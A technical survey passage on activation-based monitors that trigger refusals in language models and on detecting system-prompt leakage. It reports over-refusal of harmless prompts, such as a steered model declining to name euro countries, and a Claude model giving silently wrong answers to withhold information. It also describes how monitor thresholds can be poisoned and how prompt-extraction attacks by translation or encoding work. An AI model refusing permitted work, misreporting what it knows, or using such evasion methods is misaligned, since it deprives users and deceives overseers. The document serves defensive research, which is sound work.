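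To decide when a new threshold is needed, Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. This estimate uses every score in the pool, not just the few above the threshold. The check detected 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the rest. A check based on AUROC detected only 1.9%. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores detected more than 91.8%, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half the cases where the threshold was still fine.

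A new threshold can't restore a ranking that has deteriorated. Duan instead learned a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using the same unlabelled prompts in both. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes, meaning that each recovered at least half its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. But when Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, the more flexible one left the false-positive rate at the old threshold too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case. The operator should therefore set the threshold again after applying a mapping, then measure recall on labelled attacks.

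The stored pool needs protection too. With a pool of 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only ten prompts lie above the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of such a pool with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose so much that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator who refills the pool from unchecked live traffic runs a similar risk, because a few attacks in the pool can raise the threshold enough to let later ones through.

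## Switching the model to refusal

Once the score crosses the threshold, the system can stop the model and show a fixed message, or send the request to another model. It can also add a behaviour vector to the activations so that the model writes a refusal itself, or change the output layer, which turns the last activation into token scores. The system may first pass the exchange to a second classifier and take one of these actions only if that classifier also flags it.

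| Action | Added delay | What the user reads | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | Almost none | The same wording for every request | No answer |
| Behaviour vector | Almost none | A refusal in the model's own words, sometimes an odd one | Usually no answer |
| New output weights | The few tokens that the detector waits for | A refusal that can explain itself | Usually no answer |
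| Another model | The time that model needs to read the conversation | An ordinary reply | Often a weaker answer |

How much of the reply the user sees before the model switches to refusal depends mainly on when the monitor's score crosses the threshold. If the monitor scores only the prompt, the user sees none of it. If it scores the reply, the system can hold back the newest tokens until they have been scored, but the user has already seen the earlier ones. For a model that generates 50 tokens a second, holding back 16 tokens delays the text by about a third of a second.

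A fixed message works at any point in an answer because it doesn't depend on the model. A behaviour vector or new output weights would have to make the model switch to refusing partway through. Another model can respond to the user's request from the beginning, and the interface can replace the partial reply, although the user may already have read it.

### How CAST steers a reply

CAST, the method from Lee and colleagues, adds its behaviour vector only when the prompt meets the condition. At each layer chosen for steering, the activation h becomes

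h′ = h + f α v

where v is that layer's behaviour vector and α sets the strength. The switch f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a prompt that fails the condition leaves the model's computation unchanged. If α is too small, the model may still comply. If it is too large, the text can become incoherent.

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of typical reply openings, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. After "Explain dark matter", for example, one version apologises and the other starts with "Sure!". Both versions in a pair share a topic, unlike the randomly paired prompts used for the harm condition. The researchers averaged the activations over the opening words and took the first principal component at each layer. They chose the steering strength and layers by hand.

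The system checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds the behaviour vector as the model generates each new token of the reply. Checking once takes little compute, but the system can't detect a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent. It also can't correct a false alarm, which affects the whole reply.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused, for five of the seven models:

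| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
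| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Steering every prompt made most of the models nearly useless, while CAST kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and added few refusals of harmless ones. CAST brought some weakly guarded models close to the refusal rates of Llama 2 13B, which relies on its refusal training and refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. The larger Qwen model already refused most harmful prompts, and CAST raised that rate by only six percentage points.

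A harmful prompt can get through because the condition didn't fire or because the behaviour vector didn't produce a refusal. The results for constant steering help to tell these apart. Suppose Hermes's condition fires on a share p of harmful prompts, and is equally likely to fire whether or not the model would have refused anyway. Then

98.0p + 19.3(1 − p) = 83.3

which gives p of about 0.81. Most of Hermes's misses therefore came from the condition. The same calculation for Danube gives 0.76, but its behaviour vector also failed on nearly a quarter of harmful prompts. A perfect condition would raise Danube's refusal rate only to 77%, while a perfect behaviour vector would raise it to about 87%.

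These results come from fairly easy prompts, since the harmful training and test prompts had the same source and the harmless ones were mostly everyday tasks. The test is therefore weak evidence of performance on disguised requests or on safe questions that sound dangerous.

The refusals can also be strange, and less clear than a fixed message. When Lee and colleagues steered the small Qwen model on every prompt, it declined to name two countries that use the euro, on the grounds that the request was related to its own capabilities.

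### Joining and reversing conditions

When a rule joins CAST conditions with "or", such as those for hate speech and legal questions, the switch is

f = 1 if score_hate > θ_hate or score_legal > θ_legal, and 0 otherwise

with "greater than" reversed for any condition that fires on low scores. Using Llama 3.1, Lee and colleagues added refusals of legal and health questions to the model's existing refusals of hate speech and crime planning, and it still answered ordinary prompts.

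A rule can also subtract the behaviour vector to make the model less likely to refuse, which could help if the model turns down harmless medical questions. But Lee and colleagues found that rules which suppress refusal can weaken rules which induce it. One likely reason is that some prompts meet both conditions. For example, a question about the legal penalties for a planned burglary could match both "legal advice" and "crime planning". If one rule adds αv and the other subtracts it, the two cancel and the model behaves as if neither rule applied. An operator can avoid this by ranking the rules and applying only the highest-ranked one that matches.

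Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen domain. The builder of a health assistant then needs only a condition for health questions instead of a list of every forbidden subject. This worked on four categories absent from the training data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. In most categories, it also worked better than telling the model in its prompt to stick to one subject.

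The method works best for domains that are very different from all others. Restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions, because the hate-speech prompts were further in meaning from the other categories. This limits the method's practical value, since few operators need a model restricted to hate speech, and useful domains such as law overlap with many others.

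Reversing a condition, so that the model refuses prompts that don't match it, changes the effect of its errors. Suppose a condition recognises 90% of legal questions and wrongly matches 3% of other prompts. If it is used to ban legal questions, it misses 10% of them and blocks 3% of other prompts. If it is used to limit a legal assistant to legal questions, the assistant refuses 10% of the questions it exists to answer. The builder should therefore choose a new threshold for the reversed rule. A separate condition for harm is still necessary, because a harmful legal question is still a legal question and can pass the reversed rule.

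### Choosing a behaviour vector

Evidence from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, suggests that finding a better behaviour vector won't do much to reduce false refusals. They compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. For each kind, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. The resulting directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

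The researchers then steered three models along each direction. Their 200 test prompts contained equal numbers of harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones that it answered, harmless ones that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. The unsteered model was therefore right exactly half the time. As the researchers increased the strength, correct and incorrect refusals rose together in much the same way for every direction. The next table gives results for four directions at the strengths the researchers selected, with the refusal rate for harmful prompts first and the rate for harmless prompts second:

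| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Professional advice | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Most of these settings make the model refuse almost everything, so any two vectors look alike. The results at weaker strengths are better evidence that the directions share a trade-off. Even so, the table shows that constant steering discriminates little between prompts, since the share handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all eleven directions and three models.

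Selectivity therefore has to come from the condition, and a builder can choose the behaviour vector mainly for the kind of refusal it produces. Directions from general safety prompts led to refusals that mentioned danger or illegality. Those from SORRY-Bench categories, which include unqualified advice, produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. A trigger for legal advice should use the direction from unqualified advice, because the one from incomplete requests would make the model respond to a clear question with confusion.

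The builder also needs to check that the vector works on the chosen model. The direction from incomplete requests barely changed how often Qwen refused. The right strength also differs between models. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

The choice of direction seems to matter more when a rule is meant to suppress refusal. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time from the models' activations and counted how many harmful prompts changed from refused to answered. Removing a direction built from a single refusal category changed 0% to 73.5%, while removing one built from all eleven categories changed 69.5% to 87.1%. Removing a direction differs from subtracting a fixed vector, but the result suggests that a suppression vector would work more reliably if it were built from several kinds of refusal.

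### Steering by degrees

CAST applies either the full behaviour vector or nothing, even when two prompts have almost identical scores. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a gate, g, that can take any value from 0 to 1. If x is a token's activation and T(x) is the steered version, the new activation is

x′ = (1 − g) x + g T(x)

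The gate is a logistic regression, trained in the main experiments on 32 texts that need steering and 32 that don't. Its output sets how far the activation moves toward its steered version, so an output of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way. The system recomputes the gate for every token at each steered layer, so steering can begin in the middle of a reply and fade when the subject changes. CAST can't do this because it checks only once.

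Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate on toxic language, not refusal. They compared methods at settings that preserved most of each model's general ability. The table shows average toxicity for contrastive activation addition with and without the gate, and for CAST:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Constant steering | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
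| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Gated steering | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity on all three models, but how it compared with CAST depended on which steering method it controlled. On the larger Qwen model, four of the gated versions left more toxicity than CAST did.

It is also unclear how well gradual steering would work for refusal. Steering can make text slightly less toxic, but a partial refusal may be a hedged answer that still contains the harmful information. In one demonstration, the researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden topic and refusal sentences as the steering target. Given a story about a monkey that loved bananas, the gated models wrote about numbers, cheese or other fruit instead of refusing. The gate did protect unrelated text. A fairy tale about an old man stayed a fairy tale, while two of the three constant-steering methods turned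 it into a passage about programming.

Even with a gate, the builder has to choose an operating point, because the overall steering strength and the constant in the logistic regression determine how much the system disturbs harmless text. If the classifier can't separate the two groups, it outputs values near 0.5, and the system steers everything at about half strength.

Other methods adjust the steering to each activation. MERA makes the push proportional to the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that converts each activation into its own refusal vector, with a constraint meant to keep that vector near zero for benign prompts. For activations with 4,096 entries, a full matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,097 for a gate at one layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that such a matrix can overfit when training data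 are scarce.

### SafeSwitch and the output layer

A system can also leave the activations alone and change how the model turns them into words. SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, describe, first uses two probes to estimate

P(unsafe reply) = P(request is harmful) × P(model will comply)

Suppose a request has a 90% chance of being harmful. If the model has a 30% chance of complying, the product of the two probabilities is 0.27 and SafeSwitch lets the model respond normally. If the chance of complying is 70%, the product is 0.63 and SafeSwitch intervenes. Including the chance of complying directs the intervention towards requests that the model would otherwise answer.

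The threshold is 0.5, so even a certainly harmful request passes if the model has a 40% chance of complying. An operator can lower the threshold if misses are worse than false alarms.

The harm probe is most accurate before the model starts its reply, because the reply's tokens add noise, while the compliance probe improves as the model writes. SafeSwitch therefore waits for three tokens before it combines the two estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the F1 score for predicting unsafe replies from above 85% to above 90%. An operator can hide those three tokens from the user until the check is complete.

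The output layer normally multiplies the model's final activation H by a matrix T to score every possible next token. When the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch adds a second matrix, R, which Han and colleagues call the refusal head:

token scores = (T + R) H

R was trained on refusals written by GPT-4 that explain why the request is a problem. R affects only the last step, so the system can reuse all its computation on the prompt.

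Han and colleagues tested SafeSwitch on two sets of harmful requests and on a set of safe prompts that look harmful. Each pair in the table shows the result without SafeSwitch, then with it. Lower is better in the first two result columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | Score on safe prompts that look harmful |
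|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 19.2% → 7.6% | 73.5 → 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 28.1% → 9.0% | 70.5 → 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 36.8% → 9.5% | 74.0 → 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 37.1% → 12.6% | 79.0 → 55.5 |

The number of harmful answers fell by 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench and by 61% to 74% on TrustLLM. The drawback is clear in the last column, where scores fell by 9 to 23.5 points. Scores for following general instructions fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on trivia questions hardly changed, but such questions seldom look harmful and so are unlikely to activate the refusal head.

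The probes are still useful. When Han and colleagues left the refusal head on for every prompt, Llama's score on safe prompts that look harmful fell to 36.5, and its instruction-following score fell from 32.6 to 17.2. With SafeSwitch, the instruction-following score was 30.6.

The safety results are probably better than they would be on unfamiliar requests, because the refusal head's training data came from the same two benchmarks. In a separate test on Llama, Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on one benchmark at a time. Training on TrustLLM alone reduced harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 58.1% to 29.6%, compared with 6.6% after training on both. Training on SORRY-Bench alone transferred better, leaving 8.9% harmful answers on TrustLLM. This test restricted the refusal head's training data, so it doesn't show how well the probes transfer.

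SafeSwitch's main advantage over a fixed message is that it can explain the refusal. GPT-4 judged 70% of Llama's refusals to contain an explanation and constructive suggestions, up from 33%. The share rose from 33% to 80% for Yi. The other two models already gave explanations more than 94% of the time.

An explanation can't help much when the probe has misclassified the request. SafeSwitch sometimes flagged questions about historical events or violent games, and it missed harmful requests hidden among safe ones.

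### Training the response into the model

Circuit breakers, a training method from 2024, have no explicit score or threshold. Joad and colleagues summarise the method as training a model to move its representations of harmful content into directions perpendicular to the original ones. If a harmful request originally produced the activation (3, 4), training might change it to (−4, 3). The two activations have the same length, but their dot product is zero, so a later layer that relied on the component along the original direction would now receive zero.

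To leave harmless behaviour intact, the method also includes a training term that keeps activations for harmless text close to their original values. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a similar term in a version of their system that learns the gate and the steering together. RepBend, a 2025 method, also trains a model to change its internal representations and reduces the success rate of attacks.

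As with ordinary refusal training, the operator has no detector to maintain but also no threshold to adjust. Disrupting a harmful computation doesn't by itself produce a clear refusal, so a builder who wants one has to train for that as well.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to send some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the cybersecurity version of this safeguard uses activations. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language-model classifier. The probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

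Anthropic's public descriptions don't establish the same for its other safeguards. Its launch announcement also lists classifiers for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. It calls the classifiers "separate AI systems" and doesn't mention activations. That phrase doesn't rule out a probe, since it also covers cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers as smaller AI systems and doesn't mention activations either.

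In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers automatically and the user receives a notice. For developers who use the API, the default is to block the request and give a reason, but they can choose to have the weaker model answer automatically instead. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A false alarm usually led to a weaker answer rather than no answer, so Anthropic could accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

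A weaker answer can still be a serious loss for specialists. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Text that users didn't write can also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover files, web search results and other material the model reads.

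Falling back to a second model protects against misuse only if that model is safe to use for the request. Fallback suits dangers that depend on exceptional ability, such as finding new software vulnerabilities. A weaker model could write a threatening letter just as well, so fallback would do little against that request unless the weaker model refused. The switch can also come late in a long task. In a test of building software exploits, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

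Anthropic first planned a less visible response to requests for help with developing frontier language models. The original system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness and that the user would not be told. It listed steering vectors and changes to the prompt as possible methods. This doesn't show that Anthropic used steering vectors in this way.

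After strong objections, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice of hidden limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A false alarm does more harm when the intervention is hidden, because the user gets a worse answer without knowing to check it or ask elsewhere.

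## Withholding confidential information

Operators often give a language model text that users shouldn't see. A chatbot's system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message, may contain business rules, unreleased prices or even passwords, which shouldn't be put there. The model may also read private documents before it answers. A trigger can help keep such text private, but it has to detect something other than harm.

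Whether text is confidential depends on the deployment, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any deployment. The sentence "offer refunds of up to $200 without a receipt" is ordinary guidance in a tool for shop staff but confidential in a chatbot for their customers. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) gives the example of a random 16-character string that means nothing by itself. If the system prompt says that the string opens the customer database, leaking it could expose every customer. A reference vector for dangerous content can't capture this dependence on context. The trigger has to detect that the model is about to reveal a particular part of its context, in any wording or language.

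Telling a model to keep a secret isn't enough. Serpa and colleagues put a secret string in the system prompts of 363 models, with instructions to protect it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher got 296 of them to reveal it. Fifty others did not reveal it, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A model counted as leaking if it revealed the string even once, so the result gives little information about how often each model would leak.

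### Predicting a leak before the reply

In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would reveal its system prompt. They took 212 system prompts from a public collection, such as instructions to act as a travel adviser, and 44 extraction requests from a benchmark called Raccoon. Some requests ask for the prompt outright, while others ask for a translation or hide the request inside another task. For each of the 9,328 combinations, four models each wrote 16 replies with random sampling and one with the most likely token at every step.

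Labelling the replies was hard because a translated or encoded prompt shares few words with the original. Dong and colleagues first used ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text appears in another in the same order, and counted any reply that scored above 0.46 as a leak. A language model then checked the rest. It tended to report leaks that weren't there, for instance when a reply introduced the system prompt but didn't include it, so the researchers accepted its verdict only when its explanation mentioned translation or encoding. On 500 replies that two of the researchers labelled by hand, this combination made 8 mistakes, compared with 31 for ROUGE-L alone and 27 for the language model alone.

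A combination of prompt and request counted as a positive example if any of its replies leaked. Leaks are partly random. Only 29% of the sampled replies from Qwen-2.5-7B leaked, but 47% of the combinations leaked at least once. Labeling each combination from a single reply would therefore mark many risky ones as safe.

The probes read activations at the last token of the formatted input, just before the reply. Work on refusal suggests that this position reflects the model's decision, which makes it suitable for detecting leaks. Dong and colleagues call the pattern the probes detect a leakage "intent", meaning a hidden variable that causes the model to leak. Their main probe joins the residual-stream activations from three neighbouring layers, taken just after each attention block, and applies logistic regression. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the three layers start at layer 21 of 28.

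To test whether the probes had merely memorised examples, the researchers kept about a fifth of the system prompts and a fifth of the requests out of training. The table gives the AUROC for three open models. They couldn't probe GPT-4o, the fourth model, because its activations aren't public.

| Model | Familiar prompts and attacks | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
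| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

The probes did almost as well on unfamiliar material, although there were only eight new attacks. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, and 128 examples were enough to train a fairly accurate probe. But the probes depended on the layer they were trained on. When the researchers applied the larger Qwen's probe one layer lower, its AUROC on new prompts with new attacks fell to 0.287, meaning it mostly ranked the examples backwards.

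Every example in these tests was an extraction attempt. The AUROC therefore measures how well a probe tells successful attempts from failed ones, and says nothing about false alarms on ordinary questions. A separate test on the smaller Qwen is more informative for an operator. It combined seven attacks that use translation or encoding with 16 normal questions for each system prompt, and included 1,026 cases that leaked and 3,850 that didn't. Dong and colleagues report recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct, from which the false-positive rates follow:

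| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 89.1% | 91.0% | 2.3% |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.4 | 65.9% | 92.4% | 1.4% |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.8 | 45.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 99.5% | 75.4% | 8.7% |

The probe has the best balance, and it is the only one of these monitors that works before the model replies. Its 2.3% false-positive rate comes from about 90 false flags. The cases that didn't leak include 458 failed attacks, which an operator may be happy to flag. All or none of the false flags could have been on those attacks, so the rate on normal questions could be from zero to 2.7%. Dong and colleagues don't report recall at a stricter false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. If leaks were one request in 1,000 instead of 21% of the test, only about 4% of the probe's flags would be correct at the same error rates. These error rates may also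 be optimistic, because the test used all 212 system prompts, most of which had also supplied training examples.

The probe was weaker against computer-optimised attacks, with an AUROC of 0.845 based on only 46 successful attacks. Without retraining, it reached an AUROC of 0.897 when the researchers added a line to each system prompt forbidding the model to leak the prompt. The line itself reduced the share of replies that leaked the prompt only from 29% to 26%.

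An operator can also use the probe to compare wordings of a system prompt before release. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite five prompts ten times each. The prompt for a grandmother who recommends home remedies leaked in 228 of 704 replies in its safest version and 462 in its riskiest, though the task was the same. The probe's predictions ranked the versions in nearly the right order of leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across all five prompts.

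### Monitors that need no activations

Many operators run models with standard serving software that doesn't expose activations but does report token probabilities. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, a study by some of the same researchers, use these probabilities instead. Their monitor, LeakGauge, adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". It doesn't wait for a reply. It reads how probable the model finds each token of the added sentence:

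ℓₜ = log P(zₜ | input, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where zₜ is the t-th token of the sentence. A very small neural network turns these numbers into a risk score. If an extraction request raised the probability of "give" from 1% to 20%, for example, its ℓ would rise from −4.6 to −1.6. The system then discards the added sentence and, if the score is low, lets the model reply. It can reuse its computation on the input because the sentence came afterwards.

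Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious design, which measures how likely the model is to continue with the opening words of the secret. It worked less well and depended on the exact text. When they translated the confidential text into Japanese but left the added words in English, its AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.647 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the sentence about giving away the prompt scored 0.983. That sentence had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on unfamiliar attacks across 11 models, from 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, for both system prompts and retrieved documents.

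The researchers then trained or configured several monitors for Llama-3.1-8B on the Raccoon attacks and tested them on attacks from another collection:

| Monitor | What it reads | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, fine-tuned | Text of the request | 85.4% |
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | Text of the request | 87.2% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights | 93.1% |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Activations | 94.7% |
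| LeakGauge | Token probabilities | 96.3% |

The probe and LeakGauge, which both use signals from the model, clearly beat the two text classifiers here and almost tied with each other. Their AUROCs were 0.995 and 0.996, and the probe had a slightly higher F1 score. LeakGauge's main advantage over the probe is convenience, since it added 10 milliseconds per request and the probe added 71. The probe needed a second copy of the model because the serving software didn't expose activations. An operator whose software does expose them would avoid most of that overhead.

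The 94.7% isn't comparable with the probe's earlier recall of 89.1%. Zhang and colleagues label every extraction attempt as positive, whether or not the model would have leaked, so their test measures how well a monitor recognises attacks, which is probably an easier task. The harmless examples in their main experiments are factual questions from a public dataset, unlike requests for a system prompt. A customer asking a chatbot what rules it follows would be harder to classify. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a monitor that makes the model refuse.

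An older method waits for the reply. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, test whether a reply depends on the system prompt by computing its average log-probability per token, given that prompt:

M = (1/n) Σ log P(rₜ | system prompt, request, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

A reply that copies the system prompt is highly predictable from it, so M is close to zero. In advance, the operator estimates how M is distributed for replies written with the system prompt and for replies written without it. The test then uses the ratio

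Λ = density of M with the system prompt / density of M without it

If a value of M is four times as common among replies written with the prompt as among those written without it, then Λ is 4. PromptKeeper releases the reply only if Λ is below a cutoff chosen to limit how many leaking replies pass by mistake. Otherwise, it has the model answer again with a generic system prompt of similar length.

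Unlike ROUGE-L, this test can catch a leak in translation. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, extraction attacks produced text whose average similarity to the true prompt was 91.0 (maximum 100). PromptKeeper reduced this to 73.1, about the same as when the model had no system prompt. However, a system prompt is meant to influence replies, so a strict cutoff also removes useful behaviour. For example, a chatbot told to speak like a pirate reveals part of its prompt by doing so.

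### Leaks that nobody asked for

A monitor of requests can help only if the request shows signs of trouble. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time.

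| Writer | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid everything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The stories leaked the secret word through their subject, although the word itself never appeared. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a separate test, Opus named the exact word from its own stories in 14 of 30 trials, with up to 20 guesses in each.

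Stricter instructions mostly reversed the leak. When told to avoid anything associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The reader then tended to pick the wrong story, so reliably that the errors were also informative. Reversing each guess about GPT-5.4's stories would have given the right answer 91% of the time. Only DeepSeek's result, 47.5%, was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

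Leakage depended on how much freedom the task allowed. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked the secret in essays. Within two model families, the smallest models leaked little or nothing, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 84%, so greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem.

The prompt "Write a short story" contains no sign of an attempt to extract a secret, so a probe like Dong and colleagues' is unlikely to flag it. A filter that searches replies for the secret word would also find nothing. A test like PromptKeeper's might detect that the story depends on the secret, but Holtzman and West didn't try one. They found that telling the model to focus on a decoy word helped in some cases. For Llama 4, the leak rate of the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy's was 71%.

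These secrets are single English words in creative writing tasks, and the prompt contains little else. An account number is unlikely to suggest a setting for a story, and a longer prompt might reduce the secret's influence. The risk is greater when the fact has obvious themes, such as a company's shortage of cash, and the model writes freely for outsiders. The most reliable protection is to leave the fact out of the context when the task doesn't need it. Serpa and colleagues similarly advise keeping secrets out of system prompts altogether.

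### When a refusal gives something away

If a trigger makes a model refuse only when a reply would come close to the real secret, the refusals themselves leak information about it. Similarly, if a company spokesperson denies false rumours but answers true ones with "no comment", journalists soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. Serpa and colleagues found one model whose differing refusals could provide such a side channel, though they treat this as a single observation.

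Database privacy researchers encountered this problem long before chatbots. A database that refuses some queries to protect individuals can reveal sensitive data through those refusals (*Query Auditing*, UT Austin lecture slides). The database can avoid this by deciding which queries to refuse without using the protected values.

In symbols, let Q be the request, S the secret and D the decision to refuse. If D is a function of Q alone, then

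I(D; S | Q) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that D reveals about S to someone who already knows Q. If D also depends on S, this quantity can be greater than zero. A trigger should therefore refuse a kind of request, such as any question about the refund limit, whether the user's guess is right, wrong or absent.

Refusing harmful requests doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because the operator isn't trying to hide what counts as harmful. According to Jiang and colleagues, a safety filter only has to keep unsuitable text from the user, while a privacy filter also has to make its response look the same whether or not the original reply leaked confidential information. This is why PromptKeeper uses a generic prompt to generate a new reply instead of refusing.

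Activation-based triggers need particular care because the activation can depend on the secret's value, even if the builder trained the probe only to recognise a kind of request. This can happen because attention has brought in information from the system prompt by the last token of the input. LeakGauge's probabilities can depend on the secret's value for the same reason. A text guard that reads only the request avoids this problem, but it has lower recall.

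A builder can check whether the trigger's decisions depend on the secret's value by keeping the requests fixed and replacing the secret with other values of the same type. If the decisions change, the system could compute the trigger's score on a copy of the input that has a placeholder instead of the secret. This takes extra computation, but the trigger's decision then can't depend on the value. The protected model could still respond differently to different values, so the builder has to test the whole system as well as the trigger.

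### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model can also withhold information without refusing. In a preliminary Anthropic study published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and the wrong answers gave no sign that the model was withholding information.

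The model's activations still distinguished the right option from the wrong one. Goel and colleagues examined features, which are directions that a separately trained network had identified in the activations, and found that a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The failure came later, in the attention heads that normally carry the right option forward. Such a head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from the earlier one, then copies mostly from the highest-scoring tokens.

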